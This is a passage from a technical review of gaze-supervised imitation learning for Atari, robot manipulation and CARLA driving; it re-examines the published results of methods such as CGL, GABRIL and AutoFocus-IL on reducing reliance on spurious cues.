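Here d is the length of the vectors. An image might have 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid. Summing the gaze map within each patch and scaling the sums so they add up to one gives a matching distribution G. The gaze loss is the KL divergence from G to S. Since S also adds up to one, attention in the wrong place is penalized indirectly, as in CGL.

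Pani and Yang had no gaze recordings for their robot data, so they used predictions from a network designed for first-person video. They checked these predictions by tracking the eyes of people watching videos of the simulated tasks. The 32 regions people looked at most had a 68.6% overlap with the 32 regions with the highest predictions (shared regions divided by all regions in either set). Because these people only watched the robot, the check doesn't show where someone controlling it would look.

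*GazeAct* uses the same loss with gaze recorded from operators. An operator sees one camera at a time, but the policy receives images from two wrist cameras and an overhead camera. Software uses depth and the cameras' positions to estimate where the gaze point falls in the other two views, then refines the estimate by matching image details. On 300 hand-checked frames, the average error was 1.36 patches. In five tasks, transferring the gaze point between views failed for 29% of the targets in the right wrist camera and 21% in the left. In those cases, the method puts the gaze target at the centre of the image, regardless of what is there.

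The loss also treats each camera view separately, with attention adding up to one within each, so it leaves out which camera the operator chose to look through. That choice is one of the more informative things about their gaze.

| Method | What training compares with gaze | Gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | Gaze point predicted along with the action | Prediction error |
| CGL | Activity of the last convolutional layer | KL divergence |
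| GABRIL | Activity of the last convolutional layer | Mean squared error |
| Pani and Yang; *GazeAct* | Attention from the instruction to image patches | KL divergence |

### How much weight to give the gaze loss

Banayeeanzade and colleagues set λ to 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving in CARLA. The two values aren't directly comparable, because policies that choose among discrete actions, as in Atari, are usually trained with cross-entropy, while policies that output continuous actions, as in CARLA, are usually trained with squared error.

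By a rough calculation, the gaze loss is a substantial part of the total loss in Atari. If the gaze map for an 84 by 84 frame has one hill 15 pixels wide and the policy's activity is spread almost evenly, the mean squared error is about π × 15² / 7,056, or 0.10. Multiplying by the weight of 10 gives 1.0, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.9 for a policy guessing evenly among 18 actions.

In CARLA, the weighted gaze loss can't exceed 0.0001, because the error at each pixel can't exceed one. A steering error of 0.01, on CARLA's scale of −1 to 1, produces the same squared error. With the formula as written, gaze would matter only after the policy had fitted the recorded actions very closely. A policy can fit 71 minutes of driving that closely, but with such a small gaze term, it is important to repeat the training several times before crediting gaze with a gain. If the software adds up the pixel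 errors instead of averaging them, the gaze loss is 57,600 times as large.

Pani and Yang measured how the weight affects success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for one model trained with different weights.

| Tasks | No gaze loss | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 44.2 |
| Object | 91.7 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 50.6 |
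| Goal | 84.3 | 92.6 | 85.1 | 41.7 |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 82.0 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 41.6 |

The average gain of 8.8 points almost disappeared at ten times the best weight, and the heaviest weight halved the success rate. *GazeAct* found the same pattern on real robots. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as a soft preference. But the useful range appears narrow, and the best weight, 0.001, was identified on the same tasks used for the paper's main results, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new tasks.

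When Saran and colleagues added CGL to plain cloning, they chose α separately for each game from seven values between 0.01 and 0.9. At 0.9, the gaze loss has nine times the weight of the action loss. They list the need for so much tuning as a limitation. If they chose α by game score, the gaze method's result for each game is the best of seven settings, while plain cloning was tested with only one.

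A simplified model shows why a heavy gaze loss interferes with learning to act. Suppose that the action loss alone would lead to policy A's attention, q = (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4), and that moving away from it costs the KL divergence from q to p. Adding λ times the gaze loss makes the best attention a weighted average of q and the gaze map:

$$p = \frac{q + \lambda g}{1 + \lambda}$$

| λ in this example | Attention to pedestrian | Attention to fourth patch |
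|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The heaviest weight is best if the fourth patch contains the brake light, but it removes information the policy needs if the patch contains a mirror the driver checked a moment ago. The gaze map is the same in both cases, so the loss is computed the same way. The right weight depends on how often people act on things they aren't looking at, which varies with the task.

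The example also suggests that a very light gaze loss would do almost nothing, but the lightest weight worked best for Pani and Yang. One likely reason is that a large network can fit the recorded actions about equally well in many ways, so even a light gaze loss can make training favour one that relies on the pedestrian. A light loss is less likely to stop the network from relying on a cue that makes the recorded actions much easier to predict than the real cause does, and those cues cause the most trouble.

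Prediction error on recordings is a poor guide to the right weight for the gaze loss, so the engineer has to choose it by running the policy, preferably on routes or tasks not used in the final test.

### Why a matching map isn't enough

On their project page, Banayeeanzade and colleagues show activation maps from two policies turning left at a junction. The policy trained with gaze is active around the oncoming cars and the traffic light ahead. The policy cloned without gaze is active around traffic lights to the side, and the researchers call this "a clear sign of causal confusion". The maps are suggestive, but they can't show what either policy bases its action on.

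One problem is that a softmax exaggerates differences. Suppose the average activity in the last convolutional layer is 5 at the pedestrian and 1 at the brake light. A softmax over these two values gives 0.98 and 0.02, so on the map the policy seems to ignore the light. But the next layer receives the original activity, which is a fifth as strong at the light as at the pedestrian. That layer can multiply the signal from the light by a large weight, because the gaze loss does not limit the weights of later layers.

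The map also doesn't show what the activity represents. GABRIL averages over all channels, so one channel could record whether the light is on while barely changing the average. CGL's filter sums activity, so positive and negative values can cancel out.

Vision-language-action models can use spurious cues despite a gaze loss in even more ways. In the model that Pani and Yang trained, the loss constrains only the attention from the instruction in one layer, and the tokens that produce movements can attend directly to every image patch. Patches also exchange information in earlier layers, so the token for the cup a robot should grasp may carry details of something elsewhere on the table. A gaze loss can make such a model less likely to use a spurious cue, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

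Saran and colleagues recognise that an activation map only shows that the layer they trained with CGL "behaves as expected". So they also blurred the image around one point at a time and measured how much the output of the whole network changed. In an example from Breakout, only the network trained with CGL responded to the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player's gaze map marked two places, but the network trained with CGL did not pick up both and did no better than the one trained without gaze.

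Blurring is better evidence than an activation map because it also covers the later layers, although it can miss a cue when another part of the image gives the same information. A more direct test for a suspected cue, such as the brake light, follows from the definition of a robust policy. The researcher switches the light on and off without changing the rest of the image and checks whether the action changes.

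## Testing for reliance on a spurious cue in Atari games

Most Atari researchers add a spurious cue, usually the symbol for the previous action that de Haan and colleagues introduced, and compare game scores with and without it. They rarely run a test that changes only the cue. Scores are easy to collect, but they are only an indirect sign of what a policy relies on.

### Three measures of reliance

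The retained score is the score with the planted cue divided by the same method's score without it:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{cue}}}{s_{\text{no cue}}}$$

To measure reliance on the symbol, researchers train one policy on ordinary recordings and another on the same recordings with the symbol drawn on every image. Each policy then plays the version of the game it trained on. During play, the symbol shows the policy's own last action, so a policy that has learned to copy the symbol can get stuck repeating one action. A policy that ignores the symbol should have an r close to 1.

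The measure has several weaknesses. It compares two separately trained networks, so some of the difference is due to chance. A poor policy can have a high r because it has few points to lose. And reliance on the symbol doesn't always lower the score, since repeating the last action is a decent strategy in some games.

A direct test avoids these problems by using a single trained policy. The researcher takes N recorded images, redraws the symbol in each so that it shows a different action, leaves every other pixel alone, and counts how often the policy's choice changes:

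$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(o_i) \neq \pi(o_i')\big]$$

Here $o_i'$ is image $o_i$ with the new symbol, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy changes its action in 420 of 1,000 images. Some of those actions may have changed because the screen was altered at all, so the researcher also changes a patch of the same size in an empty part of the background. If that changes 30 actions, the symbol itself probably accounts for about 390. The test detects reliance on the symbol even when that reliance doesn't lower the score, but it doesn't measure the harm, so it works best alongside the scores.

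Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a network, are the weakest measure. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations are often subjective and unfalsifiable. They then tested such explanations by changing Atari games and checking whether the agent responded as the map suggested. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Researchers can use a map to choose which cue to test, but they still need to run the test.

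Accuracy on held-out recordings can improve as reliance on a spurious cue grows, so it isn't a suitable test for that reliance. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on five held-out demonstrations of Pong with a planted cue did not track the game score, much as de Haan and colleagues had found. Their method, OREO, hides whole objects at random during training and doesn't use gaze.

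| Study of | Scores with and without a planted cue | Test that changes only the cue | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGL | 20 games | No | Yes, but not with the planted cue |
| GABRIL | 15 games | No | Yes, for driving |
| OREO | 27 games | Partly, in Pong | Yes, with and without the planted cue |

The Pong test comes closest to testing directly for reliance on a spurious cue, and its cue, the score display, is already part of the game. Park and colleagues trained one cloned policy on the normal screen and another with the score display masked, then ran each policy on both screens. The policy trained on the normal screen played badly on both, while the one trained on the masked screen could play on both. The first policy had never seen a masked patch, which might explain why it played badly on the masked screen but not on the normal one. It had probably learned to use the score display,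 which gives little information about where to move the paddle. However, the researchers measured points won, not whether masking changed the policy's actions, and neither policy used gaze.

No gaze study in Atari appears to have run the direct test, so the evidence on gaze comes from game scores, mainly from two studies that published them for each game.

### CGL and the 571% advantage

Saran and colleagues took 15 minutes of recorded play for each of 20 games and added a symbol to the images showing the previous action. They trained policies with plain cloning and with their gaze loss, CGL, on recordings with and without the symbol, and averaged each policy's score over 30 episodes. CGL outperformed cloning by an average of 571% with the symbol and 95% without it. They conclude that gaze "greatly reduces the causal confusion".

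Most of the 571% average gain comes from one game, Hero, where cloning with the symbol scored 110 points and CGL scored 10,038, a gain of 9,051%. Without Hero, the average recalculated from the published scores is 100%. The median gain, which a single extreme game barely affects, is 49% with the symbol and 47% without it. So in a typical game, CGL's advantage over cloning was about the same with or without the planted cue.

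The figures with the symbol leave out Breakout, where cloning scored zero and a percentage gain is undefined. Counting Breakout as a large gain would raise the median with the symbol to 54%. The 95% average without the symbol has a similar problem to the 571% figure, because it includes a rise from 100 to 1,200 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Without that game, the average is 42%.

The fraction of its score that a method retains is a better measure of reliance than its advantage over cloning, since a method that plays better in general will usually still be ahead after both methods lose points. The scores in the table below come from Saran and colleagues, and the retained fractions are ratios of those scores.

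| Game | Cloning, without and with symbol | CGL, without and with symbol | Retained by cloning | Retained by CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13,255 → 110 | 19,023 → 10,038 | 1% | 53% |
| Berzerk | 331 → 102 | 367 → 322 | 31% | 88% |
| Phoenix | 1,060 → 550 | 2,194 → 1,657 | 52% | 76% |
| Enduro | 11.7 → 3.3 | 4.2 → 8.3 | 28% | 198% |
| Road Runner | 7,840 → 6,290 | 12,723 → 10,023 | 80% | 79% |
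| Ms. Pac-Man | 843 → 281 | 1,348 → 397 | 33% | 29% |
| Centipede | 4,379 → 5,321 | 6,076 → 5,809 | 122% | 96% |
| Bank Heist | 86 → 22 | 143 → 15 | 26% | 11% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 → 0 | 1,200 → 0 | 0% | 0% |

Hero distorts the average gain, but it is the best single piece of evidence for CGL. Cloning's score collapsed when the symbol appeared, while CGL kept half of its score. Something similar happened in Berzerk, but in Montezuma's Revenge, CGL went from its most impressive improvement to none.

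Saran and colleagues report that the symbol reduced scores by an average of 34.0% for CGL and 47.8% for cloning. Much of this difference comes from Enduro, where CGL's score nearly doubled with the symbol. Both Enduro scores are very low compared with the 386 that cloning reached with all the recordings, so the increase probably means little. Without Enduro, the average losses are 40.9% and 46.6%, and the difference falls from 13.8 percentage points to 5.7.

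CGL lost proportionally less than cloning in 11 games and more in eight, and the two tied in Montezuma's Revenge. If the symbol affected both methods equally, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. The median within-game difference was only 3.4 percentage points in CGL's favour. The gap between the methods' median losses is larger, at 23% for CGL and 57% for cloning, but those two medians come from different games.

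The scores also come from 30 episodes of one trained policy, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. CGL may well have reduced reliance on the symbol in Hero and Berzerk, but the rest of the table doesn't show a consistent reduction.

The same way of averaging inflates CGL's gains in the other two kinds of imitation learning, where there was no planted cue. With 300 minutes of play, CGL improved the method that infers actions from video by an average of 343%, but the median gain was about 11%. The average is high because of a 4,460% gain in Centipede. For the method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, the average gain was 390% with 30 minutes of play. This includes a gain of 3,567% in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, still far below the 1,628 that a cloned policy scored in the same game.

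### Ten methods on the same recordings

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared more methods and controlled better for chance. They trained eight policies for each method in each version of their 15 games and ran every policy on 100 random seeds. The planted cue again showed the previous action. The average gains over cloning in the table are the ones they reported. The retained scores come from dividing their published scores in each game and averaging the results over the 15 games.

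| Method | Gain over cloning, no planted cue | Gain over cloning, planted cue | Average retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| ViSaRL (map as an extra channel) | −11.8% | −1.4% | 78% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 74% |
| Contrastive gaze loss | 1.3% | 0.6% | 70% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 70% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 75% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 78% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 75% |
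| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% | 69% |
| GABRIL and gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% | 77% |
| GABRIL and OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% | 76% |

GABRIL's advantage over cloning roughly doubled when the cue appeared. Cloning's score fell by about 30% on average and GABRIL's by about 22%, so the gaze loss prevented roughly a quarter of the drop. GABRIL kept a larger share of its score than cloning did in 13 of the 15 games. If the cue affected both methods equally, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Some margins are small (only one percentage point in Alien), but the pattern is much more consistent than CGL's in Saran and colleagues' study.

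The share of its score that a method retains is not enough to judge it by. ViSaRL retained as large a share as GABRIL, but it scored below cloning on average in both versions, and it may have retained that much partly because its score was lower to begin with. GABRIL's result is more convincing because it started with a higher score than cloning and still retained a larger share of it than cloning did.

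For any one game, it is possible to separate playing better in general from withstanding the cue. If G and B are the scores of GABRIL and cloning, and $r_G$ and $r_B$ are their retained scores, then:

$$\frac{G_{\text{cue}}}{B_{\text{cue}}} = \frac{G}{B} \times \frac{r_G}{r_B}$$

In Qbert, GABRIL scored 1.08 times as much as cloning when the cue was absent and 1.62 times as much when it was present. GABRIL kept 63% of its score when the cue was added, 1.51 times cloning's 42%, so nearly all of its advantage with the cue came from losing less of its score. In Demon Attack, by contrast, GABRIL already scored 1.53 times as much as cloning without the cue, and 1.66 times as much with it. It kept only 39% of its score, compared with cloning's 36%, so the gaze loss improved its play but left it nearly as vulnerable to the cue.

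With the planted cue, GABRIL scores 25% higher than cloning on a geometric average over the 15 games, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. That is the product of a 12% advantage it has without the cue and another 12% from retaining more of its score when the cue is added. So about half of its advantage in the planted-cue test is unrelated to the planted cue. Some of that half may come from avoiding natural spurious cues such as the score display, but one can't tell this apart from other benefits of gaze, such as finding small objects sooner, using the scores alone.

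The most useful comparison is with OREO, which raised scores by as much as GABRIL without the cue. With the cue, OREO's advantage shrank slightly, and it retained no more of its score than cloning did. GABRIL retained more than OREO in 12 of the 15 games. This is fairly good evidence that GABRIL does more than raise scores, because OREO gave the same gain without the cue but not the same protection against it. However, OREO may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. In Park and colleagues' own test with the planted cue, it had the best score of eight methods in 15 of 27 games. It averaged 105.6%, compared with 73.2% for cloning, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The demonstrations in that test came from a game-playing agent, not from people.

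Adding gaze-modulated dropout to GABRIL gave the highest scores in both versions but did not improve the retained score. The combination seems to play better without depending less on the symbol.

### What the 179% compares

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report in their summary that GABRIL's improvement over cloning in Atari was around 179% larger than that of other methods. This figure compares gains over cloning, not raw scores. If one method scores 5% higher than cloning and another scores 10% higher, the second method's gain is 100% larger, but its score is less than 5% higher than the first's.

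They don't explain how they calculated the figure, and comparing GABRIL alone with the best competing method doesn't produce it. GABRIL ties with OREO when the cue is absent. When the cue is present, GABRIL's gain is 27.1%, which is 1.5 times the 17.9% gain for gaze-modulated dropout, and its score is about 8% higher.

One calculation does give 179%. The gain from GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout was 1.75 times that of the best competing method without the cue (22.7% compared with 13.0%) and 1.83 times with it (32.7% compared with 17.9%). These ratios average 1.79, or 179% of the best competitor's gain. If the figure comes from this calculation, it should be stated as 79% more, and it describes the combination, not GABRIL alone.

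### Why CGL gained so little the second time

CGL's average gains of 1.4% and 0.8% are hard to reconcile with the 95% and 571% in the first study. Games with extreme results explain part of the gap, but the median gain was almost 50% in the first study, compared with 0.1% without the cue and −1.3% with it in the second.

The amount of data is an unlikely explanation. The newer recordings average 77 minutes per game, and Saran and colleagues found gains of 95% with 15 minutes of data and 86% with 300 minutes.

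The newer games also didn't pause for the player as those in Atari-HEAD did, so gaze and actions may match the images less closely. Their actions were "sticky", meaning that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one the player chose. Both differences make the data noisier. But GABRIL learned from the same recordings and still gained 13%, so the gaze in them was useful to some methods.

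The gaze maps might matter more. If CGL received GABRIL's wide maps in the second study, it learned from much less precise guidance than its designers intended. Running CGL on the newer recordings with narrow maps would show how much the maps matter.

Tuning probably explains much of CGL's advantage over plain cloning, because Saran and colleagues had seven versions of CGL to choose from in each game and only one of cloning. If they chose the weight by game score and gaze had no effect, the best of seven equally good policies would still beat a single one in seven games out of eight, or 17.5 out of 20. CGL beat cloning in 19 games with 15 minutes of play and in all 20 with 300 minutes. If the scores of separately trained policies varied with a standard deviation of 25%, the best of seven would also average about 34% above a single policy.

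Variation on that scale is plausible. Cloning with 300 minutes of play scored lower than cloning with 15 minutes in eight of the 20 games, including Alien, where the score fell from 1,575 to 694. Mixing the styles of several players may be one reason, but luck in training is likely another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also searched for good settings for both their own method and its competitors, but averaging over eight policies makes a lucky run matter much less.

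The second study has its own source of bias, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues were comparing their own method with other people's. The two groups also disagree about the ranking. Saran and colleagues found CGL well ahead of both AGIL and gaze-modulated dropout, although they tested the dropout method only with imitation from video. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found CGL behind both. Each group's method came first or joint first on average in its own comparison, and the same is true of OREO. The second study deserves more weight on CGL because it repeated its training runs, but a comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more persuasive than either.

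### A symbol the players never saw

The central assumption of gaze methods is that gaze stays the same when the spurious cue changes. Planting the cue after the gaze has been recorded guarantees this, because the players never saw it. Saran and colleagues drew the symbol on existing recordings from Atari-HEAD. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a single set of recordings for both versions of each game, so they almost certainly added the symbol afterwards too.

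A player who did see the symbol might well look at it, because a number that keeps changing in the corner of a screen is conspicuous. Some players might also use it to check that the game had registered their key press. The gaze map would then give the symbol some weight, and a gaze loss would encourage the policy to attend to it. The score display in Pong is a fairer test in this respect because players can see it and have a reason to look at it after each point.

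The symbol's position also helps gaze-based methods. In the published examples from de Haan and colleagues and from Park and colleagues, it is a small white number at the lower left of the image, away from most of the play. A method that reduced the influence of the corners would have much the same advantage without an eye tracker. If the symbol were next to the ball in Breakout, wide gaze maps like GABRIL's would cover both.

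Drawing the last action on the screen also changes the type of problem. In the copycat problem, a policy infers its last action from changes between frames. Here, the cue is an object at a fixed location, which a gaze map can exclude. GABRIL's better retention in these games is therefore no reason to expect it to help with the copycat problem.

The strength of the cue also varies between studies. If a player changes action twice a second, the previous action matches the current one in about 90% of frames at 20 frames a second but only about 80% at 10. A higher frame rate therefore makes the symbol a better predictor, and a model is more likely to rely on it. Cloning lost 48% of its score on average in Saran and colleagues' test and 30% in the later one. Frame rate may be one reason for the difference, along with the different games and amounts of data, so retained scores aren't directly comparable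 between studies.

A harder version of the test would take little work. Researchers could show the symbol to players while recording them, placing it near where play is happening in some games and in a corner in others. They could then redraw the symbol in the recorded images and count how many of each policy's actions change. Banayeeanzade and colleagues already have eight policies per method trained with the corner symbol, so redrawing the symbol and counting the changed actions for those policies would need no new recordings or training.

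## Testing gaze-trained policies in simulated driving

In the Atari tests, researchers had to draw the spurious cue on the screen, but driving policies also pick up cues that nobody planted. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) give an example from Learning by Cheating, a published policy for the CARLA simulator. The car sometimes stops at a red light and then sets off when the opposing traffic moves, although its own light is still red. Opposing lanes often get a green light together, so the oncoming cars' movement predicts the driver's action without causing it.

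The same policy sometimes ran red lights, or stayed stopped after the light turned green. To find out what affected its output, Biswas and colleagues used the same kind of blurring test as Saran and colleagues. In a frame just before the light turned green, the most influential region was the base of the traffic light, which looks the same whatever colour is showing.

### Blurring what the driver looked at

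To correct this, they recorded seven licensed drivers in DReyeVR, the virtual-reality version of CARLA. After a practice route, each driver followed road signs along four routes. Three drivers stopped early because of motion sickness and four recordings were faulty, which left 17 drives and about 70 minutes of data. Software removed the saccades and combined the fixations from a 15-second window into each gaze map. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 125 metres in that time, so the map can mark things that no longer matter.

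Their gaze loss uses two altered copies of each training image x. One copy, $x_{gaze}$, is blurry where the driver looked, and the other, $x_{rest}$, is blurry everywhere else. If d is the distance between the network's internal representations of two images, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gaze} = \max\big(d(x, x_{rest}) - d(x, x_{gaze}) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

The loss is zero when blurring where the driver looked changes the representation by at least α more than blurring the rest of the image does. Suppose α is 1, blurring the pedestrian changes the representation by 2, and blurring everything else, including the brake light, changes it by 3. The loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training changes these values to 4 and 2, the loss falls to zero, even though the network still responds to the rest of the image. The policy could therefore keep using the brake light, as long as it responds more strongly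 to the pedestrian.

This loss has an advantage over matching an activation map because it depends on how the network responds when the image changes. It also works for networks without convolutional layers. But a blurred brake light may still look red, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are unlike anything the policy normally receives. They suggest deleting objects from the image would be more direct.

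Seventy minutes is too little to train such a policy from scratch, so they continued training the published one. They trained some versions on only the human drives and others on a mix of those drives and recordings of CARLA's autopilot, which have no gaze data. They tested each version on the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark, which covers six towns, two of which are not in the training data. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The last column of the table shows how much the regions that affect the policy overlap with the drivers' gaze maps, where 1 is a perfect match.

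| Further training | Losses | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives | Gaze only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives | Actions and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and autopilot drives | Actions only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and autopilot drives | Actions and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Autopilot drives with synthetic gaze | Actions and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

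The fairest comparison is between the two versions trained on human and autopilot drives, where the gaze loss raised the score by 1.80 points, or 23%. Each figure is a single score without an error bar, and all of them are very low out of 100. Such gains can also vary between sets of routes. In an earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2022), adding the human drives without any gaze loss raised the score on 26 other routes from 16.4 to 20.28, or 24%. On Longest6, the same step raised the score by 11%. A 23% gain from gaze on one set of routes is therefore encouraging but not strong evidence.

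The overlap figures add little, because Biswas and colleagues measured overlap by blurring parts of the image, and the gaze loss trains on the same kind of blurring. The policy that matched the drivers' gaze most closely drove the worst. A policy trained on synthetic gaze drove the best, although it matched human gaze no better than the original policy did.

The synthetic gaze follows a set of rules. It stays on one object for a while, then usually moves to the object in view that ranks highest on a fixed list (the vehicle ahead, pedestrians, stop signs, traffic lights, the vanishing point, then oncoming vehicles). With the published probabilities, each look lasts about six seconds on average if the object stays in view, whereas human fixations last a fraction of a second. Biswas and colleagues suggest that synthetic gaze works better because it is a cleaner sign of what matters. That is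 plausible, but the policy trained with synthetic gaze also copied the autopilot instead of people, and they didn't train a policy on the same drives without gaze.

### GABRIL on familiar and new routes

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested more gaze methods in CARLA, including the contrastive loss from Biswas and colleagues. They trained one policy per method on their 200 demonstrations. They then tested the policies on routes from the training data with a different random seed, and on new routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. The paper doesn't make clear whether they sampled 40 routes of each kind or 40 in total.

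| Method | Score, seen routes | Score, unseen routes | Gain over cloning, seen | Gain over cloning, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 49.68 | 17.03 | – | – |
| CGL | 37.06 | 11.60 | −12.6 | −5.4 |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 46.40 | 14.23 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| ViSaRL | 48.83 | 13.40 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| GRIL | 49.59 | 25.27 | −0.1 | +8.2 |
| AGIL | 52.74 | 25.44 | +3.1 | +8.4 |
| Contrastive gaze loss | 54.35 | 18.03 | +4.7 | +1.0 |
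| GABRIL and gaze-modulated dropout | 56.54 | 18.92 | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| GABRIL | 57.90 | 25.55 | +8.2 | +8.5 |

GABRIL's driving score was 8.2 percentage points higher than cloning's on seen routes and 8.5 points higher on unseen ones. The paper reports these differences as percentages, but the relative gains are 17% and 50%. The second is larger because cloning scored much lower on the unseen routes.

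The paper's summary reports that GABRIL improved 76% more than the next best method in CARLA. This matches the results on seen routes, where GABRIL gained 8.22 points and the contrastive loss gained 4.67. On unseen routes, which matter more for causal confusion, GABRIL beat AGIL by 0.11 points and GRIL by 0.28. These differences are too small to separate the three methods, since only one policy was trained per method.

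GRIL drove no better than cloning on the routes it had trained on, but scored almost 50% higher on new ones. This would be expected if the policy relied less on scenery specific to the training routes. GABRIL gained about the same number of points on both sets of routes, which could equally mean that it drives better in general. GRIL's improvement on new routes is surprising because predicting the gaze point does little to stop a policy from using a spurious cue.

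Even the best methods lost about half their score or more on new routes. A policy trained on ten routes may never have seen some of the junctions, so the drop isn't necessarily due to causal confusion.

### Maps from a vision-language model

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reused the same driving data to test whether software could replace the eye tracker. A vision-language model receives a sample of frames from each drive, describes the task and lists the objects that may appear. An object detector then finds these objects in every frame, and tracking software follows them. Whenever an object enters or leaves the scene, the vision-language model receives the new frame and the driver's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action. For example, it can keep a pedestrian on the road and drop one on the pavement.

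The map has a Gaussian at the centre of each selected object, plus fainter and wider ones at its positions in the previous four frames. The selection stays fixed until the set of visible objects changes, so it may miss a pedestrian who was already in view and then steps onto a crossing, as Gong and colleagues point out. Because the model is given the driver's action, it may also respond to braking by selecting whatever usually explains it, whether or not this driver responded to that object.

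The training loss also differs from GABRIL's. With g as the map and ψ(o) as the output of the last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\big\|(1-g)\odot\psi(o)^2\big\|_2$$

The AutoFocus-IL loss penalises activity most where the map is zero and not at all where it is one. Suppose one channel out of 500 has an activity of 3 at the brake light, and the other channels are silent there. GABRIL averages over channels, so its value there is only 0.006, whereas the AutoFocus-IL loss includes the full 3² = 9. However, the AutoFocus-IL loss does not encourage activity at the selected objects. Any difference in score between AutoFocus-IL and GABRIL may therefore come from the loss, its weight or the maps.

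Gong and colleagues made a second version of the test by adding icons along the top edge of every image. A red circle showed braking and an arrow showed steering, with a thicker arrow for more throttle in the previous time step. They trained every method on both versions and ran each policy 20 times on seen routes and 20 times on unseen ones. The retained scores in the table are ratios of the published driving scores.

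| Method | Seen | Unseen | Seen, icons | Unseen, icons | Retained, seen | Retained, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 47.83 | 12.20 | 32.77 | 8.83 | 69% | 72% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 39.46 | 11.87 | 32.51 | 9.19 | 82% | 77% |
| ViSaRL | 44.52 | 9.96 | 35.57 | 15.26 | 80% | 153% |
| GRIL | 50.08 | 21.93 | 44.31 | 16.62 | 88% | 76% |
| AGIL | 53.89 | 28.71 | 33.90 | 21.87 | 63% | 76% |
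| GABRIL and gaze-modulated dropout | 42.34 | 22.43 | 38.08 | 12.60 | 90% | 56% |
| GABRIL | 55.23 | 19.94 | 40.66 | 19.72 | 74% | 99% |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.36 | 30.17 | 44.73 | 26.76 | 72% | 89% |

AutoFocus-IL had the highest score in all four conditions. Its lead over cloning was large, especially on unseen routes, where it scored two to three times as high as cloning. Its lead over the best gaze method was 7.1 points on seen routes and 1.5 on unseen ones. With icons, the leads were 0.4 on seen routes and 4.9 on unseen ones. The paper's text gives the first two leads as more than 2.2 and 1.7, which doesn't match its chart. The standard errors for AutoFocus-IL are about 3.9 points on seen routes and 2.8 on unseen ones. If the gaze methods' scores are equally uncertain, none of these four leads is clearly more than chance.

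AutoFocus-IL's scores are weaker evidence that it resists the icons than they first appear. On seen routes, its score fell by 17.6 points when the icons were added and cloning's fell by 15.1, so the two kept almost the same share of their original scores. On unseen routes, AutoFocus-IL and GABRIL kept a larger share than cloning, but the scores were too low for these ratios to be reliable. ViSaRL's score rose by half with the icons, though misleading icons are unlikely to have improved its driving. As with the Atari symbol, the demonstrators never saw the icons.

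The paper's headline figure, a 104% improvement over cloning in CARLA, appears to be the average of the four relative gains. Two of those gains are very large because cloning scored only 8.83 and 12.20 on unseen routes. Averaging the scores first gives 41.0 for AutoFocus-IL and 25.4 for cloning, an improvement of 61%.

Much of that improvement depends on the older positions in the map. When Gong and colleagues left them out and marked only the objects in the current frame, the average score fell to 28.3, which is 2.9 points above cloning but lower than GABRIL's 33.9. Older positions help when the detector briefly misses an object. They also widen the marks from 15 pixels to about 37 after four frames, so the loss suppresses less of the road around each object. Whichever effect is larger, the shape of the map seems to matter at least as much as who or what chose the objects.

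### How far the two CARLA studies agree

AutoFocus-IL provides a second set of scores for the same gaze methods on the same demonstrations, though it isn't an independent check because all four GABRIL researchers also worked on it. GABRIL's gain over behavior cloning was 7.4 points on seen routes and 7.7 on unseen ones, close to the 8.2 and 8.5 in the first study. GRIL again gained little on seen routes and much more on unseen ones.

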